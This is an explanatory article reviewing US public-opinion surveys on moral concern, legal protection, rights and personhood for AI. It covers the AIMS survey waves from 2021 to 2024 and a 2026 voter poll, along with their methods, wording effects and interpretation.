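# Surveys of Public Attitudes toward Moral and Legal Consideration for AI

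## What is being measured: moral concern, protection, rights and personhood

Since about 2020, psychologists and pollsters have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems deserve moral concern, and whether the law should protect them, give them rights or treat them as persons. Most of the respondents live in the United States. The questions cover systems people already use, such as chatbots and robot vacuum cleaners, and systems nobody has built, such as a working digital copy of a human brain.

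Governments made a few gestures toward legal status for AI before much was known about public opinion. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, and Tokyo granted residence to a chatbot called Shibuya Mirai. For *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) searched the academic literature in August and September 2020 and found 294 relevant works. Philosophers and lawyers had written the largest shares, and data on public attitudes were scarce.

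Later results can seem to contradict one another. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people routinely leave AIs out of the moral circle, the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral consideration, yet express some concern for AI welfare and AI rights. The results differ partly because the questions are about different things.

### Moral consideration, protection, rights and personhood

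Moral consideration means giving weight to a being's interests for that being's own sake. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kick a dog because it hurts the dog is giving the dog moral consideration, whether or not the law forbids the kick. Some researchers call what they measure "moral concern".

Legal protection means that the law forbids certain treatment of a being, whether or not the being holds rights of its own. Laws against cruelty to farm animals typically work this way. The farmer has a duty and the state enforces it, but the cow has no claim that anyone could bring to court on its behalf. A legal right belongs to a holder who is owed something and can demand it, either directly or through someone acting for them. Legal personhood is the status of an entity that can itself hold rights or duties in law. Humans have it, and so do companies, which own property, sign contracts and pay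 damages. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) gives a further example, the Whanganui River, which New Zealand recognised in 2012 as a person with its own "rights and interests".

People can support some of moral concern, protection, rights and personhood for AI without supporting the others, so accepting personhood does not imply accepting the rest. A person may think it wrong to torment a machine that can suffer but not want a law against it, because she doubts that anyone could prove the suffering. Another may think the machine feels nothing but want the law because he worries that people who practise cruelty on lifelike robots will treat humans worse. Harris and Anthis found both concerns among scholars, for the machines themselves and for the effects on humans, and they use "moral consideration" loosely enough to cover either. Someone who supports a ban on cruelty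 may also oppose granting a right, since a right would give the machine a claim against its owner, perhaps even a claim not to be switched off. Legal personhood does not require moral concern either. Companies are legal persons although nobody supposes that they suffer, and a respondent might favour personhood for delivery robots only so that injured pedestrians can sue them.

Rights and personhood are harder to separate in legal theory, because anything that holds a legal right is to that extent a legal person. But many survey respondents will associate "person" with human beings, voting and property, so someone may readily grant a machine a right against torture yet be reluctant to call it a person.

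### Sentience and subjective experience

Many of the questions depend on whether an AI can feel, and researchers often give respondents a definition of sentience. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has repeated its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey with US adults since 2021. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues report in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) that the survey defines sentience for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". Happiness and suffering are examples of such experiences.

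*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, is about the capacity to perceive or feel from a first-person point of view, which is broader than sentience. A machine that saw colours from its own point of view but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would have subjective experience but not sentience. Survey figures for the two are therefore not interchangeable. If respondents apply the definitions consistently, at least as many should credit a given system with subjective experience as with sentience.

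The conditions in a survey question matter as much as its definitions. Someone who agrees that sentient AIs deserve protection may be sure that no AI will ever be sentient, so her answer doesn't imply that she supports protecting the chatbot on her phone. A question about AI in general doesn't set this condition.

The term "AI" is also broad. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, told respondents that "artificial beings" and "robots/AI" covered robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs, with or without a body, now or in the future. Respondents may therefore have pictured things as different as a robot vacuum cleaner and a copy of a human brain.

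### The width of a moral circle

The philosopher Peter Singer described the moral circle as a boundary, with every being either inside or outside it, and psychologists at first measured it that way. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) describes a checklist on which respondents select the entities for which they feel morally obliged to show concern. Selecting more entities indicates a larger circle. Researchers have put babies, farm animals, robots and whole brain emulations (computer simulations of an entire brain) on such lists.

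The number of entities people place in their moral circle depends on how the task is framed. In three studies, *Expanding the moral circle* (Laham, 2009) found that people who decided which entities to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who decided which to include. Presumably people leave an entity where it started when they have no firm view about it, and many people will have no firm view about AI.

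Crimston and colleagues built their Moral Expansiveness Scale to record degrees of moral concern as well as its boundary. Respondents read a list of 30 entities, three from each of ten groups, and place each in one of four regions. The list includes family members and terrorists. The inner circle (3 points) is for entities that deserve the highest concern, where the respondent has "a moral obligation to ensure their welfare" and feels personally responsible for their treatment. The outer circle (2 points) is for entities that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes (1 point) are for entities that deserve minimal concern and to which the respondent has no personal obligation. The region outside the boundary (0 points) is for entities for which concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". Total scores can range from 0, if every entity is placed outside the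 boundary, to 90, if every entity is placed in the inner circle.

The table shows the full American list, with placements by an invented respondent. The last column gives the average points per group in the first study. For that study, Crimston and colleagues used answers from 117 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Group | Entities | Invented respondent's placements | Her points | Average in the 2016 study |
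| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family and friends | Family member, close friend, partner or spouse | All inner | 9 | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, neighbour, co-worker | All outer | 6 | 6.40 |
| Revered people | US president, US soldier, charity worker | Fringes, outer, outer | 5 | 5.39 |
| Stigmatised people | Homosexual person, mentally disabled person, refugee | All outer | 6 | 5.35 |
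| Outgroup | Foreign citizen, member of the opposing party, person of another religion | Outer, fringes, outer | 5 | 4.52 |
| High-sentience animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | Outer, outer, fringes | 5 | 3.85 |
| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | All fringes | 3 | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | Chicken, fish, bee | All fringes | 3 | 2.64 |
| Plants | Redwood, apple tree, rose bush | Fringes, outside, outside | 1 | 2.52 |
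| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | All outside | 0 | 1.10 |
| Total | | | 43 | 44.21 |

Her score of 43 is close to the average. The standard deviation was 12.3 points, so a 33 or a 55 would also have been unremarkable. The total combines how many entities a person cares about with how much they care about each. Someone who put 14 entities in the inner circle, one on the fringes and the remaining 15 outside would also score 43, despite drawing a much sharper line between who counts and who doesn't.

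Adding a 31st entity, a robot, raises the maximum to 93. If the respondent leaves the robot outside, her total stays at 43. If she places it on the fringes, her total rises to 44, but her share of the maximum falls slightly, from 47.8% to 47.3%. Another respondent, who agrees with her about everything else but puts the robot in the outer circle and the bee outside, also gets 44. The total is nearly useless as a measure of attitudes to AI, so a reader needs to know where each respondent placed the robot. Even then, a place on the fringes indicates only modest concern, since by definition it carries no obligation.

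Researchers have since shortened the scale, in *Moral expansiveness short form* and elsewhere, and some have included AIs. Pauketat and Anthis used 12 entities, including robots, which lowers the maximum score to 36 and makes each placement count for more. They recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific, and 283 passed the attention check. According to Ladak and colleagues, people placed "artificial intelligence" and "robots" at the fringes, further from the centre than apple trees and murderers. The same paper cites Rottman and colleagues, who found that people placed a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car at the fringes too.

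In the 2016 study, plants and villains ranked lowest, below human outgroups and both groups of animals. Together, the studies suggest that AI comes last, behind outgroups, animals and plants, but this inference combines results from different samples and lists. The sample that placed robots below murderers was left of centre and was surveyed in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

The newer study by Ladak and colleagues found a similar pattern for animals. They had 975 US residents rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities on numerical scales. Every AI scored above a rock and below an ant on moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. The highest-scoring AI was a robot dog called Jennie. These respondents also came from Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a Prolific sample from 2024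 and a nationally representative one, so the broad order is probably more reliable than the exact positions.

Murderers and robots also end up near each other for different reasons, which the rings don't show. Murderers have forfeited concern, while most people presumably think robots never had the feelings that would earn it. New evidence about machine feelings might therefore move robots inward, but it wouldn't change where murderers are placed.

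### Dividing a fixed amount of concern

The Moral Expansiveness Scale lets respondents put all 30 entities in the inner circle. Waytz and colleagues (2019) instead asked people to divide a fixed number of "moral units" among circles that ran from immediate family outward to everything in existence, so a unit given to one circle could not go to another. No circle was specifically for AI.

The two methods can rank the same people in opposite orders. For example, two hypothetical respondents, Anna and Ben, might each rate a sister, a stranger, a cow and a robot. Anna puts the first three in the inner circle and the robot in the outer circle, scoring 11 out of a possible 12. Ben puts his sister in the outer circle and the other three on the fringes, scoring 5. By this measure, Anna's circle is much wider.

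Then Anna and Ben each divide 100 units. Anna gives 70 to her sister, 20 to the stranger, 8 to the cow and 2 to the robot, because her sister comes first if she has to choose. Ben, who has no strong attachments, gives 31 to his sister and 23 to each of the others. Ben now looks expansive and Anna parochial. Anna rated the robot higher than Ben did on the rings, but he gives it many more units. Both are consistent, because the rings record how much each entity matters taken alone, while the units record shares of a total, which may be large for Anna and small for Ben.

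It is unclear whether real concern is scarce in this way. *The developmental origins of moral concern*, a study of children, found that older children completely excluded fewer entities than younger children but did not show more concern in total. That would fit a "quota" of compassion that people spread more thinly as they grow up, though the study did not test this directly.

Crimston and colleagues had the burdens of moral concern in mind, so their descriptions of the rings mention obligation and responsibility. But their respondents never had to take concern away from anyone. For AI, the better measure depends on what people would have to give up to recognize it. A ban on tormenting companion robots takes little from anybody, so ratings without a fixed total are a fair guide to how people would feel about it. A right that competed with human interests, such as an owner's freedom to delete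 software, is closer to the task in which respondents divide a fixed number of units.

### Question formats

Most surveys use formats other than rings or units. The simplest asks people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. Pauketat and Anthis, for example, had respondents rate from 1 to 7 their agreement that "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Items like this can name an exact policy and give a percentage that is easy to report. They cannot show what a respondent would give up for the policy, and they are open to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Across five papers in the published review, *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, agreement with statements favourable to future moral consideration ranged from 9.4% to 70%, and the wordings, nationalities and samples differed too much for the reviewers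 to find a trend.

Sliders record finer differences. Ladak and colleagues asked "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?" on a scale from 0 to 100, which works well for comparing a chatbot with an ant. The scale has no natural threshold, however, so someone who answers 20 might vote for a cruelty law or dismiss the idea. People also use the scale differently, so comparing entities is safer than interpreting any single score.

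Forced-choice questions require respondents to favor one option over another. Researchers may describe a dilemma in which saving a person means destroying a robot, or show two machines and ask which would be worse to harm. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles whose features vary at random (for example, only one machine may have a human-like face), which lets researchers separate the effect of each feature. These designs are poor at measuring how much respondents care about the machines overall. A respondent who thinks neither machine matters still has to pick one, and her answer looks the same as that of someone who cares about both.

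Some studies measure behaviour, which asks more of people than stating an opinion. Crimston and colleagues invited participants to join a letter-writing campaign for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal personhood for chimpanzees. Each extra point on their scale multiplied the odds of joining by about 1.06 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.11), which is weak evidence of a link between ring placements and action. Pauketat and Anthis measured moral consideration for AI by letting people donate any part of a $2 bonus to one of five organisations. The options included the World Wildlife Fund and Mercy For Animals, and a donation to either is hard to interpret as concern for AI. Scores from different formats also do not measure a single quantity. The same researchers gave respondents eight measures in all, and a factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together, sorted these into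 three clusters: the minds people perceived in AIs, how far they extended their moral circle in principle, and what they would do in practice.

*Moral Concern for AI* comes closer to measuring behaviour toward an actual system. Its 498 American participants played a three-round game with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In each round they could take a small bonus by harming the AI, which then vividly simulated suffering, or decline it and be thanked. Although participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, they harmed the model in only 1.4 of the three rounds on average. It is hard to know why they gave up the money. They may have cared a little about the model in case it could feel something, found the display unpleasant, or disliked the thought of being someone who would harm it. Turning down a small bonus also does not show that someone would want a law protecting AI.

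## The AIMS survey: American opinion since 2021

The AIMS survey mostly asks people whether they agree with a statement, the simplest of these formats. The Sentience Institute put many of the same statements to national samples in 2021, 2023 and 2024, so the answers can show change over time. The first wave came a year before the release of ChatGPT. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports the results from 2021 and 2023 and describes them as the first nationally representative data on the subject.

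### Samples, weights and definitions

Each wave surveys a new sample, so the results can show changes in the country's average opinion but not which people changed their minds. The Institute surveyed 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in November and December 2024. It also ran a supplementary survey in 2023, which coincidentally also had 1,099 respondents.

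The polling company Ipsos recruited the respondents from online panels, with quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reports that some categories, such as income and education, still did not fully match the census after recruitment. The researchers therefore weighted the answers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in their account of the first wave, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, identify the method as raking. Raking adjusts the weights to match the census on one characteristic at a time, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. For example, if people without a degree make up 50% of a sample but 65% of the population, each of them counts as 1.3 people and each graduate as 0.7, before the adjustment for the next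 characteristic.

Weighting makes a sample more representative but its estimates less precise. The 1,232 respondents in 2021 gave about as much information as an unweighted sample of 942. Later samples needed less correction, with effective sizes of 1,109 in 2023 and 1,023 in 2024. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the census doesn't record, for instance if people who join survey panels are unusually interested in technology.

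The researchers gave respondents the definitions of AI and sentience described in the previous section. They left "moral circle" and "welfare" undefined, and they acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood these terms. Most of the statements about treatment and policy specify "sentient robots/AIs", which is important when comparing AIMS with polls about AI in general. A long questionnaire about sentient AIs may also lead respondents to think such AIs are possible. Partly for this reason, the researchers let people answer "no opinion", and in 2021 between 14% and 18% did so on a typical statement about sentient AI.

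The researchers also average related items into indices, which are more reliable than single items. The table describes six of these indices and gives their unweighted 2024 averages, which Pauketat and colleagues published in 2026.

| Index | What it averages | 2024 average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caution | Support for global bans on developing AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids | 4.82 |
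| Activism | Nine items on policies and campaigns to benefit AIs, including legal rights and welfare standards | 3.81 |
| Treatment | Six items, including respect, the moral circle and the wrongness of torture | 3.98 |
| Perceived threat | Possible harm to oneself, to people in the USA and to future generations | 4.72 |
| Moral concern | Concern for each of 11 kinds of AI, such as personal assistants and companion robots | 2.94 |
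| Mind perception | Ratings from 0 to 100 of current AIs' emotions, feelings, analytical thinking and rationality | 45.61 |

The first four indices run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with a midpoint of 4. On average, Americans in 2024 leaned towards caution, saw AI as somewhat threatening, were neutral about how sentient AIs should be treated, and leaned slightly against the policies and campaigns. Moral concern has a different response scale. For comparison, on that scale AI video game characters scored 2.46 in 2021 and exact digital copies of human brains scored 3.33.

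These averages look less favourable to AI than the percentages in most accounts of the survey, partly because the researchers treat "no opinion" differently in each. For the percentages, they exclude people with no opinion and count "somewhat agree" as agreement. For the indices, they include everyone and score "no opinion" as 4, which pulls the average towards neutral. If 48 out of 100 people agree with a statement, 35 disagree and 17 have no opinion, the published percentage is 58% (48 out of 83).

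### Opinion in 2023

The table compares the main results from the first two waves. The first five rows give percentages among people with an opinion. The last row gives the percentage who answered "yes" when "not sure" was also an option.

| Statement or belief | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| Supports developing welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59.0% | 57.5% |
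| Sentient AIs deserve inclusion in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% |
| Supports granting legal rights to sentient AIs | 37.2% | 37.7% |
| Supports a global ban on developing AI sentience | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Some existing AI is sentient | 18.1% | 18.8% |

In 2023, nearly twice as many people agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect as supported giving them legal rights. Unlike respect, which requires nothing specific of anyone, a legal right might restrict what owners and companies can do. It is harder to explain why more people supported standards to protect the well-being of sentient AIs than would include those AIs in the moral circle, since caring about a being's well-being is most of what inclusion means. Some respondents may have wanted the standards for other reasons, such as discouraging cruelty in general. Others probably didn't know what a moral circle was, so the moral circle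 figure of 44.6% is perhaps the least informative in the table.

Counting people without an opinion lowers the first five percentages. Pauketat reports that in 2021, 14.5% had no opinion on legal rights and 16.9% had none on the ban. Among all respondents, therefore, about 32% supported legal rights and about 48% supported the ban, which means the ban had a majority only among people with an opinion.

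Acquiescence bias may have raised the figures too, since nearly all the statements about how people should treat sentient AIs favour the AIs. The researchers take some reassurance from the answers to statements less favourable to AIs. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues report, 80.1% agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans and 69.2% that AIs may harm future generations. But these answers do little to rule out the bias, because a respondent who agrees with everything would agree with those statements too.

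The spread of the answers is better evidence that people were thinking about the content. In the same wave, 81.6% agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them, while only 30.3% agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world. Indiscriminate agreement could not produce this 51-point gap, but it could have raised all the percentages, so the ranking of the statements is more reliable than any single percentage.

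Respondents' answers about AI sentience depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2021, when asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 34.8% said yes, 23.7% said no and 41.5% were unsure. Yet the average respondent put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 60%. The two results are compatible if many of those who were unsure gave a figure around 50%.

In 2023, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. The researchers excluded people who thought it would never arrive and counted those who thought it already had as answering zero. Both choices lower the median.

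### What changed and what stayed the same

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), the report on the second wave, lists nine statistically significant changes among 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce four or five "significant" results even if opinion had not changed. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the changes they call significant.

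Perceived threat rose, as did mind perception, especially the belief that current AIs can think analytically. Respondents also reported more exposure to news and stories about AI, estimated a higher chance of sentient AI within 100 years, and expressed more concern for animal-like companion robots. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* also reports a significant rise in the overall index of moral concern for specific kinds of AI.

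The 2023 report calls public opinion largely consistent with 2021, while the later paper emphasises the increases over the same period. Both descriptions are defensible, because people's perceptions of AI changed more than their views on policy. Support for legal rights went from 37.2% to 37.7%, well within sampling error. Agreement on respect, the moral circle and welfare standards fell by one to four points, and none of those falls was statistically significant either.

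The survey cannot show whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two waves, caused these changes, because there was no comparison group that had not heard of ChatGPT and many other things happened in those 17 months. The rise in perceived analytical ability is consistent with ChatGPT's influence, since millions of people had by then seen a chatbot write essays and computer code. But the rise in concern for animal-like companion robots has no obvious connection with a text chatbot.

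Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that growing attention to the dangers of AI may make people less willing to protect it. Perceived threat rose while support for protective policies fell slightly, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off. The fall may be noise, and moral concern for specific kinds of AI rose over the same period. National averages also do not show whether the people who became more afraid were the ones who became less protective.

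Mind perception apparently rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell back by 2024. The average of the four mind ratings was 45.5 in 2021, calculated from the published means for each item, and 45.6 in 2024. The 2024 figure is unweighted, so the comparison is rough, but the weights that year were mild and would probably not change the average much. The ratings were similar even though the question is about AIs that exist at the time, which by late 2024 included chatbots far more capable than anything on the market in 2021.

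Beliefs about sentience barely changed between 2021 and 2024. In 2024, 17% thought that some existing AI was sentient, compared with 18.1% in 2021 and 18.8% in 2023. Asked whether AI sentience is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure, each within two points of the 2021 result. One reason may be that many respondents still had little contact with anything they recognised as AI. Only 29% of the 2024 national sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the listed experiences, which included talking about AI with friends or family.

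The 2024 answers may also be out of date. Pauketat (2026) says in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the Institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but she gives no results from either. The report she and her colleagues published a month later stops at 2024. They have put the full 2024 data online, so other researchers can check individual items.

### Support for a ban on sentient AI

Support for a global ban on developing AI sentience rose from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in the main 2023 survey and 66% in 2024. The increase from 2021 to 2023 narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The full rise of about eight points is roughly three times the standard error for samples of this size, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

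In the 2023 supplement, however, 69.5% supported the ban, eight points more than in the main survey of the same year. Two national samples from one year differed by as much as the entire change from 2021 to 2024. The surrounding questions may explain some of that gap, since people who have just answered several questions about the dangers of AI are probably more likely to support a ban. The upward trend is therefore less certain than the majority support among people with an opinion, which appeared in every national sample.

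Most people want to ban sentient AIs and also say that sentient AIs deserve respect. These views are consistent, because a person may think that nobody should create machines that can suffer and that anyone who does create them owes them decent treatment. Similarly, someone can oppose breeding dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe and still insist that the dogs already born receive good care. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium on creating machines with conscious experience because they might suffer on a large scale. Pauketat and colleagues partly based their caution items on his proposal.

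The evidence suggests that many ordinary supporters of the ban do not share Metzinger's reasons. If concern for the AIs were the main motive, people who gave sentient AIs more moral consideration should have been more in favour of caution, but in the 2021 data the two were uncorrelated. Caution rose with perceived threat, and the more cautious respondents expected the welfare of sentient AIs to be a less important issue in the future. Support for banning the development of sentience was also higher than support for banning the use of sentient AIs for labour without their consent. Someone who wanted the first ban for the AIs' sake would presumably want the second as well, although, as the researchers point out, some respondents may have found it odd to speak of an AI's consent.

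Support for other bans also suggests a wider unease about technology. In 2021, bans on AI-enhanced humans (63.4%) and on robot-human hybrids (64.6%) were more popular than a ban on AI sentience, and people can support those bans without worrying that machines might suffer. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* found that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Some of the 80% who think AIs should be subservient may not want sentient AI because it could have a claim to something better than subservience.

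Supporters of the ban may still care about AI suffering. Two of the three items in the caution index concern altered humans, so a correlation with the index is only indirect evidence about the ban on sentience. A correlation of zero can also occur when two groups support the ban for different reasons. Suppose that 60% of the people who care most about sentient AIs support the ban to prevent suffering, and 60% of the people who care least support it out of fear. Caring would then be uncorrelated with support for the ban, even though half the supporters wanted to prevent suffering.

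The published percentages set loose limits on how many people held both views. In 2021, about 48% of all respondents supported the ban and about 62% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, assuming a typical number had no opinion on respect. These figures add up to 110%, so between about 10% and 48% of respondents must have held both views. About 32% of all respondents supported legal rights, but they could all be different people from the 48% who supported the ban, so there is no minimum for that overlap.

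Support for the ban therefore does not by itself show either hostility to AI or concern for its welfare. A survey could separate the motives fairly easily by asking supporters whether they would still want the ban if sentient AIs were certain to be harmless, and whether they would still want it if the AIs were certain to be happy.

### How the predictions failed

Before the first wave, the research team registered predictions of the results as 80% credible intervals, meaning ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. They wanted to know where they were wrong about public opinion. If opposition to AI rights had been much stronger than they expected, for instance, they would have considered putting more work into its causes.

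Of the 77 results, 53 (69%) fell inside the team's intervals, compared with the 62 or so expected if the team had judged its own uncertainty well. Another 18 were above the predicted range and 6 were below it. The team concluded that it had underestimated how much moral consideration the public gave sentient AIs. The intervals came from only two people, because the other two members who made predictions had used a stricter definition of agreement that left out "somewhat agree".

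In March 2022, after the survey had closed but before its results were public, the Institute asked forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, to predict five of the results. Between 30 and 47 people answered each question. The table shows their median forecast, the range of the middle half of the forecasts, and the published result. The last column gives the result recalculated as a share of all respondents, including those with no opinion.

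| Item | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Published result | Share of all respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI sentience could be possible | 38.6% | 27–51% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Ban on developing AI sentience | 24.4% | 13–38% | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| Legal rights for sentient AIs | 14.8% | 8–25% | 37.2% | 31.8% |
| AI welfare is among the most important social issues | 3.7% | 1.5–6.7% | 30.3% | 26.7% |
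| AIs may harm future generations | 65.7% | 53–78% | 69.2% | 62.6% |

The forecasters did well on whether AI sentience is possible and on harm to future generations, but their forecasts were far too low on the ban, legal rights and AI welfare. Part of the error may come from the exclusion of people without an opinion, because the questions asked what percentage of US adults agreed, and a forecaster could reasonably have taken that to mean all adults. But this explains only a small part of the error, since the results for those three items are well above the middle half of the forecasts even as shares of all respondents (last column).

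Pauketat interprets the forecasters' errors as an underestimate of the public's moral and social consideration for sentient AI. This fits the results on legal rights and AI welfare better than the result on the ban, which many people seem to have supported out of fear. Forecasters who had only overestimated the public's hostility to AI would have guessed too low on support for rights and too high on support for the ban. These forecasters guessed too low on both, so they seem to have underestimated how readily people agree with strong statements on a subject they have rarely thought about.

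The question about AI welfare is the clearest case. In 2021, when few Americans had probably given the subject any thought, more than a quarter of respondents agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world. Far fewer would probably have named it if a pollster had asked them to list the world's most important issues. The forecasters' prediction of 3.7% was far below the survey result, but it may be closer to the share of Americans who really considered AI welfare a priority.

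## Why support for legal rights ranges from one in ten to four in ten

In 2023, 37.7% of the US adults with an opinion in the AIMS survey supported granting legal rights to sentient AIs. In a June 2026 survey from The Center Square, a news service, only 11% of registered US voters said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Another 77% thought people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and 12% were not sure (*Poll*, 2026).

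These figures come from surveys that differ in almost every respect.

| | AIMS, 2023 | Voters' Voice Poll, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 1,169 US adults | 2,585 people, with results for registered voters |
| Dates | April and May 2023 | 1 to 4 June 2026 |
| Which AIs | Sentient robots and AIs | Advanced AI systems |
| Status on offer | Legal rights | Eventual eligibility for legal rights or personhood |
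| Task | Agree or disagree with a statement | Choose between rights and treating AI as a tool |
| People with no view | Left out of the percentage | Counted |
| Rest of the questionnaire | Moral and social questions about AI | A wide range of political issues |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of almost 27 points. Noble Predictive Insights' *The Center Square Voters’ Voice Poll* gives a margin of error of 1.9 points for an earlier wave of 2,500 voters.

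The exact wording of the 2026 question is less certain because The Center Square's article paraphrases the options without printing the question. The article describes the rights option as "legal rights or personhood" in one place and "legal rights and personhood" in another. Someone who favours rights but not personhood could choose only the "or" version.

### People without an opinion

Part of the gap comes from how people without an opinion are counted. The 37.7% support in the 2023 AIMS survey excludes them, while the 11% in the 2026 poll is a share of all voters, including those who were not sure. If the share of AIMS respondents with no opinion on legal rights was the same in 2023 as in 2021, about 32% of the whole sample supported them. Excluding the unsure voters would raise the 2026 figure to 12.5%. The gap is about 21 points if everyone is counted in both surveys, and about 25 if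 people without a view are excluded from both.

### "AI" and "sentient AI"

The 2026 option did not mention sentience, and there is some evidence of how much that omission affects support. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the supplementary AIMS survey of May to July 2023, which reused statements from the main survey but removed the word "sentient" from many of them. Support for legal rights was 26.8% without the word and 37.7% with it. Both surveys drew on the same kinds of panels and weighted the answers to the census. With samples of this size, the margin of error for the difference is only about four points.

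The two questionnaires also differed in more than the word "sentient". The main survey had a clear moral framing, while the supplement was about risk and safety and asked about risks such as human extinction before the moral questions. The ban on AI sentience, worded identically in both, got eight points more support in the supplement. If a different questionnaire can raise support for a ban by that much, it could also lower support for rights by several points, so the 10.9-point difference probably overstates the effect of "sentient" alone. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign the two wordings within an otherwise identical questionnaire.

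The word "sentient" also seems to matter less for some statements than for others. In the main survey, 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. A majority of the supplement's respondents said the same of AIs in general, and they also tended to agree that torturing AIs is wrong. Torture implies a victim who suffers, so people may assume the AIs are sentient when a statement mentions torture. "Legal rights" doesn't imply sentience, so a respondent who reads it without "sentient" may well picture a chatbot or a vacuum cleaner.

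People were much more supportive when the supplement specified suffering. Pauketat and colleagues asked what would follow if a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, developed the capacity to suffer. Most respondents agreed that people should then protect its welfare and avoid causing it unnecessary suffering. About half agreed that "we must respect their personhood", nearly twice the share who supported legal rights for AIs in general in the same survey. The comparison is loose, since respecting someone's personhood may mean no more than treating them decently, but it suggests that people are far more willing to grant AIs some standing once they accept that the AIs can suffer.

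The 26.8% is the better AIMS figure to compare with the 2026 poll, because neither question required the AI to be sentient. If people without an opinion are included, assuming the same share as in 2021, the AIMS figure falls to about 23%, which leaves a gap of roughly 12 points between the surveys. The word "advanced" in the poll's question may have raised its figure slightly, if some voters took it to include the ability to feel.

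Other questions in the 2026 poll may also have affected its results. The poll asked about AI regulation, and The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* reports that 45% of voters thought there was too little and 13% too much. If that question came first, voters would have just been thinking about keeping AI in check and would presumably find the "tool" option more attractive.

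### Agreeing with a statement and choosing between two

Acquiescence bias could explain some of the remaining 12 points. Someone who has never thought about rights for robots reads a statement in favor of them, thinks of a reason they would be a good idea, and ticks "somewhat agree". AIMS counts her as a supporter. The 2026 poll didn't ask people to agree with a single statement, and reading the alternative would have reminded her of a reason against these rights.

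The poll could also have lowered support among people whose agreement was sincere, because it made respondents choose between keeping AI under human control and giving it some rights. A person can want both, just as children have legal rights while under their parents' control.

AIMS suggests that many people support both AI subservience and AI rights. In 2021, 80.1% of respondents with an opinion agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, and 37.2% supported legal rights for sentient AIs. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found no clear relation between believing in AI subservience and moral concern for AIs. Based on that finding, a rough guess is that people who support rights are as likely as anyone else to want subservience. About 30% of respondents (80.1% of 37.2%) would then hold both views, and about 7% would support rights without subservience.

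A forced choice would split that 30%. If all of them chose the tool, support for rights would fall to 7%. If about one in six chose rights, it would be 12.5%, which matches the 2026 result with unsure respondents excluded. The format could therefore produce the whole difference between the surveys, even if nobody changed their mind and the word "sentient" had no effect. This calculation shows only what is possible, and it relies on two different samples and on treating "subservient" as equivalent to "a tool". A pollster could test it cheaply by asking the same voters about control and rights in separate questions and counting how many said yes to both.

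Taken literally, the other wording differences in the poll should have raised support. Agreeing that AIs should "eventually" be "eligible" for rights is easier than agreeing that anyone should grant them rights now. The tool option included the word "always", which should have put off anyone who could imagine an exception. Offering rights "or" personhood also lets people agree if they support only one of the two.

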